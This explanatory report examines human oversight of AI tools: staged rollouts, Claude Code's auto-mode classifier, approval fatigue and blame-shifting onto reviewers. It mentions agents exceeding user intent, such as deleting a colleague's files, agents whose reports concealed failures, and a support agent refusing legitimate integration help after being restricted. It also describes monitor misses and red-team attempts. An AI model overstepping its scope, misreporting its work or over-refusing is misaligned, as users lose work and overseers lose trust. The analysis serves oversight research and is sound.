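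The Bureau of Labor Statistics accepted the code a model assigned to a case when the model's confidence passed a threshold, and otherwise left the case to a person. Measure describes choosing the threshold by trying every value from 0 to 100%, combining the machine codes above it with the human codes below it, and comparing the result with the experts' answers. The Bureau thus chose the division of labour that gave the best final codes, which need not be the one with the most automation. To guard against unexpected events, Measure advises moving slowly, keeping people involved and continually retesting the model on a held-back sample.

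According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, the model assigned only 26% of occupation codes, and no others, in 2014. By 2019 it assigned about 85% of all codes. In 2020 the Bureau sent every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" back to human coders, because such cases were new and common. It returned them to the model after adding Covid cases to the training data. The share fell again in 2023, when the Bureau adopted a new version of its injury classification and some old training examples did not translate cleanly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* gives the shares for each type of code:

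| Survey year | Occupation | Nature of injury | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 14% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 93% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 81% |

Occupation codes belong to a separate classification, and their automated share rose in 2023 while the share for nature-of-injury codes fell by 23 points. The extra human work therefore went mostly where the change had occurred. These percentages measure how much of the coding the Bureau automated, not how accurate the final codes were.

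### A government chatbot, an invoice system and a help desk

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) spent almost three years testing GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public's questions from official guidance. No official approves each answer before the user reads it, so GDS limited who could use the tool and studied samples of its answers.

The first experiment, described in the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), had five phases. The first three were internal and included an exercise in which colleagues tried to make the system misbehave. A dozen users then tried the system, and after that GDS invited 1,000. Nearly 70% of those surveyed found the answers useful, but experts judged them less accurate than GOV.UK needs, and GDS went back to improving the system. Some users had dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK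 name. GDS might well have launched the system if its criterion had been user satisfaction.

*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) lists the six criteria GDS later settled on: whether answers stick to the retrieved guidance, whether they address the question, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability, and the risk of inappropriate content. Each change had to improve at least one criterion without making another worse. In two further pilots, more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026). GDS counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published content, and many of the failures answered only part of a question.

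The pilots also included 508 attempts to trick the system into giving a harmful or inappropriate answer, and all of them failed. By the 3/n rule, this suggests that similar attempts would succeed less than about 0.6% of the time. It is much weaker evidence about future attackers, who can learn from the failed attempts.

In March 2026 the Government Digital Service (GDS) made the chatbot available in its app without publicity. Its *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people used the chatbot over the following weeks, and that GDS announced the full launch in May after finding that it performed as well as in the pilot. The steps were careful, but GDS did not publish a minimum accuracy for the launch, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

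Uber has a system much closer to the invoice example. *Advancing Invoice Document Processing at Uber using GenAI* describes a tool that extracts details from supplier invoices and shows them beside the original document for an employee to review. Uber reports 90% accuracy overall and 99.5% on about a third of invoices. The average time to handle an invoice fell by 70%. Uber plans to remove human review in cases where the tool has historically been 100% accurate.

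Whether that criterion is sensible depends on how much history there is. Forty perfect invoices from a supplier are evidence only that the error rate is below about 7%. A perfect record over 3,000 invoices would be strong evidence.

Salesforce, a business software company, began cautiously with the AI agent on its customer help site. According to Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team*, the team planned a four-week rollout, starting with 10% of logged-in users. Employees reviewed the first week's conversations, fewer than 150, by hand. They found that the agent mistook questions about a product called "live chat" for requests to talk to a human, and that in one conversation it recommended a competitor's product. A few weeks after the launch, the chief executive, Marc Benioff, told the team it was being too conservative, and the team sped up the rollout.

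Mistakes had become rare by then, so Benioff may have been right. But even 150 perfect conversations would have supported only the claim that the error rate was below 2%. Ten months after its debut, the agent was handling 45,000 conversations a week, so a 2% error rate would have meant mistakes in 900 of them. Salesforce reports that the agent resolved about 85% of its conversations, which measures how often customers got help rather than how often the answers were correct. The company also sells the product, so it had a commercial reason to move quickly and describe the result favourably.

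### Testing the person and the tool together

A tool's error rate is not enough to decide whether to change the way people work, because the final result also depends on those people. The best way to test the people and the tool together is a randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, an unusually large trial in Swedish breast screening that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways.

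In the trial's standard arrangement, two radiologists read each examination. In the AI arrangement, a tool scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Examinations scoring 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of these examinations had a single reader and that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial tested less supervision rather than none, since every examination still had a human reader.

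The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening missed them. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the arrangement met that standard. The trial did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, because the data were compatible with a change between 35% fewer and 18% more.

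Screening with AI detected a larger share of cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women, 98.5%. These results are strong evidence for this arrangement. They also show that measuring a rare error takes a lot of data, because the main comparison was based on roughly 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other.

The researchers checked safety before the final result was available. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. That was enough to show that detection had not fallen, though the interval cancers took up to two more years to appear. An accounts department could do something similar on a small scale by assigning suppliers at random to the old process or the new one, comparing the error rates after a month, and waiting for the year-end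 audit to find the errors each process had missed.

The trial used version 1.7 of its AI model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version retrospectively with version 2.1 and found that the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers the shares were almost identical, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The update was probably an improvement, but in the Swedish arrangement the score determines which women get a second reader, so a clinic that installs the new version divides the work differently from the trial.

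For this reason, the test should restart whenever the tool gets a new version or new instructions. After the Salesforce agent recommended a competitor, the team told it not to discuss competitors, and it then refused to help a customer connect Salesforce to Microsoft Teams. The repeat test can be much shorter than the first. A company that has kept 1,000 invoices with independently confirmed codes can run the new version on them the same day, then run it silently on live invoices for a few weeks before letting it post anything.

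### How users give an agent more freedom

Individual users often relax their supervision without any formal criteria. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows a permission prompt before each action by default, but users can turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

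Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.) Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It argues that a legal requirement to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

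The figures fit that reading but don't establish that watching the agent works. Someone who approves every action can correct the agent at a prompt and rarely needs to interrupt, so interruptions would rise when the prompts disappeared even if users paid no more attention. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic did not measure how many of the agent's errors users missed.

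Anthropic's figures for its own staff come closer to measuring results. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, the model itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and the product was improving at the same time.

Anthropic acknowledges that the default settings explain part of the rise in automatic approval, since everyone starts with the prompts switched on. It also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it and see whether it works. In law, medicine or finance, checking an output may take as much expertise as producing it. Even in software, harder work sometimes got less supervision. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human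 involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones.

### What a good record can hide

Suppose one invoice in 5,000 is for a land purchase, and the tool always codes land purchases wrongly. A random sample of 3,000 invoices has a 55% chance of containing none. The company could then correctly conclude that the tool's overall error rate is below 0.1%, even though the tool gets every land purchase wrong. A trial that runs from March to May would also miss anything that happens only at year end, however many invoices it includes.

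Extensive testing doesn't remove this problem. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* discusses a reported case in which GOV.UK Chat left out a threshold and didn't ask the user for the information needed to tell whether it applied. The answer relied on authoritative guidance, and the service had been through years of trials. Collecting unusual cases helps, as does a fixed rule that sends new suppliers and very large payments to a person regardless of the tool's record, but neither helps with a kind of case nobody has thought of.

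Reviewers may also work harder during the trial than afterwards, because they know someone is measuring the result. The Swedish mammography trial enrolled women for 20 months, so a brief burst of effort probably doesn't explain its findings, and routine screening programmes in Denmark and Germany have also reported finding more cancers with AI. Most offices have no comparable evidence. Even in medicine, evidence from after a tool's introduction is scarce. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* screened 628 records and found only 18 empirical studies that met its criteria.

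A bored reviewer can make a tool look more accurate in the company's records. Suppose the invoice tool keeps making 200 errors a month while the reviewer's catch rate slips from 80% to 40%. Genuine corrections fall from 160 to 80, and a manager who reads the log may conclude that the tool makes half as many errors and no longer needs close review. In Texas courts that use AI to check electronic filings, staff spent less and less time reviewing as the system improved. The National Center for State Courts' *Improving document processing with automation* puts the system's accuracy at about 60% at first and almost 95% later, above human performance. Without that measurement, the decline in review time could just as well have been due to tired staff. The courts started with one type of case and expanded only after seeing the results.

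The best protection is to keep independently checking a random sample of the tool's output for as long as the tool is in use. The staged approach is weakest where people want human approval for reasons unrelated to error rates, such as a rejected job applicant's need for someone to argue with.

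## The case for replacing routine approval with automated checks

Approval rules and supervised periods depend on employees reading what they approve. People who favour automated checks argue that employees stop reading when a tool requests approval too often. A coding agent may request approval for hundreds of small actions in a day, nearly all of them harmless, and its user gets into the habit of approving them without looking, which is known as approval fatigue. On this view, a second system should screen the actions, and people should decide only the few that matter.

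People were paying less attention to repeated security warnings even before AI agents, according to research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

Even an attentive user may not be able to tell what approving a prompt would allow. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, some of them also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits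 whatever the script contains. Incident reports cover only what went wrong, so they can't show how often approval prevents harm.

### How Claude Code screens actions

Claude Code still asked for approval by default when Anthropic gathered its figures on how experienced users give the agent more freedom. In August 2026 the company began replacing that default with "auto mode", in which automated checks take the place of most permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the product's current documentation, auto mode is now the standard setting for interactive sessions on every plan. An action goes through these steps:

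1. Claude Code applies any fixed rules the user has set, such as "always ask before this command" or "never run it".
2. Actions that only read information, and edits to files in the user's working folder, mostly go ahead without further checks.
3. Almost everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks the action.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task.
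5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. It resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's original design. A quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two together blocked 0.4%. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent tries another way.

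The second stage also lets through a larger number of dangerous actions. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change does not give it permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

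Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

### The evidence from August 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they reviewed the requests, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work, which is more informative. People seem to push back when a decision is big enough to be worth their time, although some may have rejected a sound plan because they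 preferred a different approach.

An experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers measured attention more directly. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

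Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

A second check by these testers would also have added little. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too.

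Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that allowed this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

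Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. They might have been more careful at work, although a real deadline could also have made them less careful. The artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the sharp decline over a session, since the setting was artificial throughout. The experiment also measured only how many dangerous commands the testers and the classifier stopped, not how many harmless ones they would have blocked.

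The comparison of real sessions is weaker. Users chose their own mode, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The safety system may also have flagged different kinds of session in the two modes. If it flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented nothing. The grading model could also have made mistakes, and Anthropic does not report checking the model's grades against human ones.

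Despite its headline figures, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Selective escalation

An accounts department can apply the same idea by sending only the doubtful invoices to a person, which is called selective escalation. Suppose the tool again makes 200 errors in 10,000 invoices and gives each code a confidence score. Suppose also that the 1,000 invoices with the lowest scores contain 150 of the errors, and that a reviewer who sees only those invoices catches 80% of the errors in them. In this invented example, the reviewer catches 120 errors by checking 1,000 invoices, as many as the earlier reviewer caught by checking all 10,000 with a 60% catch rate.

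Overcorrection falls as well. The reviewer who checked everything and changed 1% of the correct codes introduced 98 errors. Only 850 of the 1,000 uncertain invoices have correct codes, so the same rate introduces about nine. The month ends with roughly 89 errors instead of 178. Reviewing only the uncertain invoices would add as many errors as it removes if the reviewer changed about 14% of the correct codes, compared with 1.22% for the full 10,000, because errors are much more common among the uncertain invoices.

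The result depends heavily on the two assumptions:

| Errors among the 1,000 least certain | Reviewer's catch rate | Errors caught | Original errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 80% | 120 | 80 |
| 150 | 60% | 90 | 110 |
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 120 |
| 20 | 80% | 16 | 184 |

In the bottom row, the confidence score is useless, so the 1,000 invoices the company picked are no better than a random selection. Checking the confidence scores against a sample, as in the staged introduction, would test the first assumption.

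The score will still miss errors in outputs that the tool rates as high-confidence. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a classifier that sorted software tools by what they could do, such as delete files or spend money. When a simulated user banned one kind of action, the classifier let through 14% of the tools that the ban should have covered. Sending the low-confidence cases to a person reduced this only to 11%, because most of the classifier's mistakes had high confidence scores.

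The assumption about the reviewer is more doubtful. People should pay closer attention when they find an error in one invoice out of seven than in one out of fifty, and older research on vigilance gives some support for that. But Yan also ran an experiment in which asking people less often did not make them noticeably better at deciding. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

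One group approved or refused all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions by itself and passed on the other ten, including all seven of these. People in this group still blocked only 53.9% of the seven, though the difference between the groups is small enough to be chance. Screening cut the average time spent on decisions from 142 seconds to 120.

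A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, only 40% of excessive actions were blocked in this group, the lowest share of the three groups.

Eighteen actions are too few to produce much fatigue, so the experiment could not show the main benefit people expect from screening. Nobody's real money or messages were at stake, and some of the excessive actions were mild. For example, about 88% of the people who approved everything themselves let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might have welcomed. The results are still a reason to measure the reviewer's catch rate on escalated items instead of assuming it will rise.

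### What Amazon's security staff recommend

In April 2026, three security specialists at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, published *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarises the company's advice to the US standards agency. The document warns that requiring approval for every action may overwhelm reviewers and make approval a reflex, "shifting liability to humans who have been placed in a position to fail".

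AWS would start by having people decide whether to allow operations that could do serious damage, such as changing valuable live data, making payments or sending sensitive information outside the company. It would relax this requirement for one type of operation at a time, using records of what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. Some limits would stay in place however good the record became.

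AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applying stricter approval to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. By default, an action should not go ahead if nobody responds in time.

Amazon and Anthropic disagree about what should do the sorting. Amazon wants fixed rules to make the final decision, because hostile text in a document could lead a language model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk. Anthropic lets a language model judge the actions that fixed rules have not already settled, but reduces this danger by not showing it the documents. A rule that sends every payment above €10,000 to a manager will work however persuasive the invoice is, but it will miss a fraudulent payment of €9,900, which a language model could catch. An office can use both methods, and Claude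 Code's users can add their own fixed rules.

Like Anthropic, Amazon sells products that do what it recommends, and its retail business has moved towards more human review. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes several serious outages of Amazon's shopping site in one week, including one that blocked checkout and account access for six hours. Internal documents mentioned a trend of incidents linked to AI-assisted code changes. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki.

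Amazon responded by adding senior engineer reviews for AI-assisted changes. This fits the principle of reserving human review for high-stakes decisions, since a code change can take down a shop used by millions. It also suggests that companies may learn which changes are high-stakes only after something goes wrong.

### Shared blind spots

A checker that has the same information as the tool can make the same mistake. If the invoice tool codes a van hire as travel because the invoice doesn't show that the van was for the office move, a second model that reads the same invoice will probably make the same error.

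Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found this problem in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They gave each agent 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded which actions its checker approved. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files but didn't say whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved the deletion.

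Across the tasks, the checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions. There was no statistically significant evidence that they could tell the two apart. These results are compatible with the 89% in Anthropic's experiment because the planted commands there were clearly dangerous, whereas deleting old files is an ordinary command that was wrong here only because the files belonged to someone else.

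Stronger models did not reliably improve the checkers. When Yang and colleagues sent the same requests to stronger models, the checkers for Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more. Claude Code's misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

Stating the missing rule did help. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the user's request nor anything the agent had looked up contained the rule that the action broke. After the researchers added a sentence stating the rule, for example that only the user's own files could be removed, the checkers missed between 8% and 26% of those actions and wrongly blocked at most 3% of permitted ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rule included from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions.

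This answers the objection well when somebody can write the rule down. But the researchers took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a real user would have to think of the restriction beforehand. Approval prompts have an advantage here, because someone who sees a colleague's name in one may realise what they forgot to say, provided they are still reading the prompts.

### Misses that nobody sees

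In the example, selective escalation leaves 9,000 invoices that no person looks at. They contain 50 errors, about one in 180, and nobody can learn about these errors from the reviewer's corrections. Claude Code has a similar gap. It lists the actions its classifier recently blocked, but an action the classifier wrongly allows simply runs.

Supporters of automated checks can reply that routine approval hides errors too, because a clerk who approves a wrong code without reading it leaves the same record as one who checked it carefully. Automation also frees time to look for errors that got through. If an accountant checks a random 300 of the 9,000 unreviewed invoices each month, the samples will contain around 20 errors over a year. That is enough to reveal a common type of mistake, but a rare one could go unnoticed for much longer.

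Sampling works less well when a single miss can do lasting damage. An accountant can correct a wrong expense code in the next month's books, but if an agent deletes the only copy of a database, discovering the error in a later sample won't restore the data. For such actions, a fixed rule that requires a person's decision, or a technical limit that makes the action impossible, is safer than a classifier that is accurate on average.

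### A result that no person decided

The remaining objection is about responsibility. If a classifier allows a harmful action, nobody considered and chose that action. The user may not have chosen the classifier either, since auto mode is now the default. In this case, the same company supplies both the agent and the check on it.

One reply is that someone still made important decisions, like the finance manager who tests the invoice tool and limits its use instead of approving every invoice. Engineers who use auto mode seem to accept a similar responsibility. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, as saying, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." When he works on live infrastructure, Kunsman turns auto mode off and checks each action himself.

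Kunsman can make that choice because he understands the systems, controls the settings and can slow down when the work is risky. An employee whose manager has set the thresholds and the hourly target may not be able to do any of this. The reply is also little help to a rejected job applicant who wants a person to reconsider the case. Automated checks are therefore easiest to defend for frequent, reversible actions with rules that someone can state in advance, and hardest for decisions about people.

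## The case that sign-off moves blame onto employees

In the invoice example, a clerk who catches 60% of the tool's errors approves the other 80 every month. A more careful clerk who catches 90% still approves 20 a month, or 240 a year, with their name beside each one. The provider could halve the missed errors by halving the tool's error rate, and the company could give the clerk fewer invoices to read, but the clerk can do neither. Critics of sign-off think an employee's approval usually stops few errors and mainly settles who gets blamed for them.

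### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gave this pattern its best-known name. When a largely automated system fails, a person takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation. That person is usually the nearest operator, who had only limited control over what happened. The name comes from the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash so that it absorbs the force and protects the people inside.

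One of her cases is Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and shut off the backup pumps that had started automatically. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and the gauge they relied on instead was misleading. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, but had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error.

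Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The aircraft made the pilots' mistakes harder to correct. At the steepest angles the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped, so each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, but Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

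Elish traces part of the problem to the way regulators certify equipment. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. If the autopilot met that standard, only the pilot can be said to have failed. An AI provider whose manual tells users to check every output can use the same reasoning to blame users for errors.

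Not every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. It could deliver a dose and then show an error suggesting that it had not, so technicians repeated the treatment. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and by the time the public heard of the accidents, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when the news breaks before the investigation and they had a visible chance to act. An office reviewer always had a visible chance to act, because the software records the approval.

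Elish chose famous accidents that illustrate her idea, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. She also writes about public perceptions, mostly American ones, not about what courts decide.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, based an argument about policy on a similar suspicion. He collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

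Green first argues that people cannot do what these policies require. An official who approves everything can satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions on paper. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and judges in several parts of the United States have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, frequently treating Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. Under policies that require meaningful oversight, officials should be able to disagree with the tool, understand it and weigh other information. Most officials in high-stakes work can already disagree. Explanations sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Green mentions an exception, a child welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of their tool's errors.

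Promising oversight that doesn't work is harmful because it makes a doubtful tool look safe enough to use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as the judges used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the tool has no purpose unless it changes some sentences, in which case it has to be good enough to do so.

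The promise also shifts responsibility to front-line employees. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said the technology had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Investigators using such an unreliable tool had good reason to look for other evidence, so the people who made the arrest were not blameless. But they had not chosen the tool, and the chief and companies who had chosen it attributed the whole failure to the investigation.

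Green's remedy is to make the institution justify both the tool and its oversight before using either. An agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all. If it is, the division of work would depend on how trustworthy the tool is for that task and how much the decision calls for individual judgment:

| | Little need for discretion | Much need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy tool** | Mostly or entirely the tool | Mostly or entirely people |
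| **Untrustworthy tool** | Mostly or entirely people | People only |

In the two cells marked "mostly or entirely people", the agency could use the tool only if rigorous research showed that it helped. Developers would test people and the tool together, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use it. Oversight would count as ineffective until somebody showed otherwise. The agency would then publish its reasons, and the public or an elected body would have to approve them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use without the council's approval.

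This argument is compatible with automating some work. Coding routine invoices with a well-tested tool belongs in the top left cell. Green warns that too much human involvement there could make decisions worse, as the overcorrecting clerk does.

A company has no city council to answer to, but it could still carry out the first stage by measuring its clerks' catch rate before relying on their checks. One objection is that a committee can approve a report without reading it, just as a clerk can with an invoice. Green also concedes that nobody has yet worked out how to get strong public participation. But a committee at least makes one decision with test results in front of it, instead of 10,000 a month.

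### Agents that make oversight harder

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi extend the criticism to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that overseeing an agent falls almost entirely to its user, while the developer decides what the user can see. The user must judge whether each step is safe while trying to finish a task. The long, technical record of those steps grows faster than anyone can read it. The agent's stated reasoning may not be what led to its actions, and some agents have produced reports that concealed failures.

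*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, points out that an agent can reach a right answer in a wrong way, so its user has to review how it worked as well as the result. That takes time, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using an autonomous agent. An employer therefore has a financial reason to keep the approval step without paying for the hours it needs.

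Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also think that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them, because they get less practice at the underlying work. They describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve plans that are easy to skim, developers treat those approvals as a sign of quality, and training then produces more plans of the same kind. The loop is plausible, but they do not demonstrate it. Some of their evidence for declining skills comes from users' own reports and early studies of tasks such as essay writing.

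Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because search engine users judge a document, whereas agent users are asked to authorise actions while a plan is still unfolding. They partly accept that better explanations and logs would help, but no screen design can fix a shift that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject.

The remedies they propose include pauses that make users think, fewer and better-chosen approvals, monitoring of review quality, training, breaks, and roles that reward careful checking. The reviewer controls few of these. The developer controls the screens, and the employer controls the hours, training and targets. Blame can therefore shift to the reviewer without anyone intending it.

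### Who took the blame in four cases

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her, each time discarding the record of where she had been. When it identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's software delayed braking for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take over.

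Vasquez looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that her phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip and that she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on a different phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

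The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor, though under its rules it does not assign blame. Its chair, Robert Sumwalt, emphasized the company's role more and called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts that prosecutors had declined to charge Uber, which reached a settlement with Herzberg's family.

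Uber had several ways to prevent the death. It had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also caught 18 operators using their phones in under a year. Yet supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's. Afterwards Uber brought back the second operator, installed cameras that raise an alert when the operator looks away, and kept the Volvo's braking switched on. Its simulation suggested that its later software would have prevented the crash.

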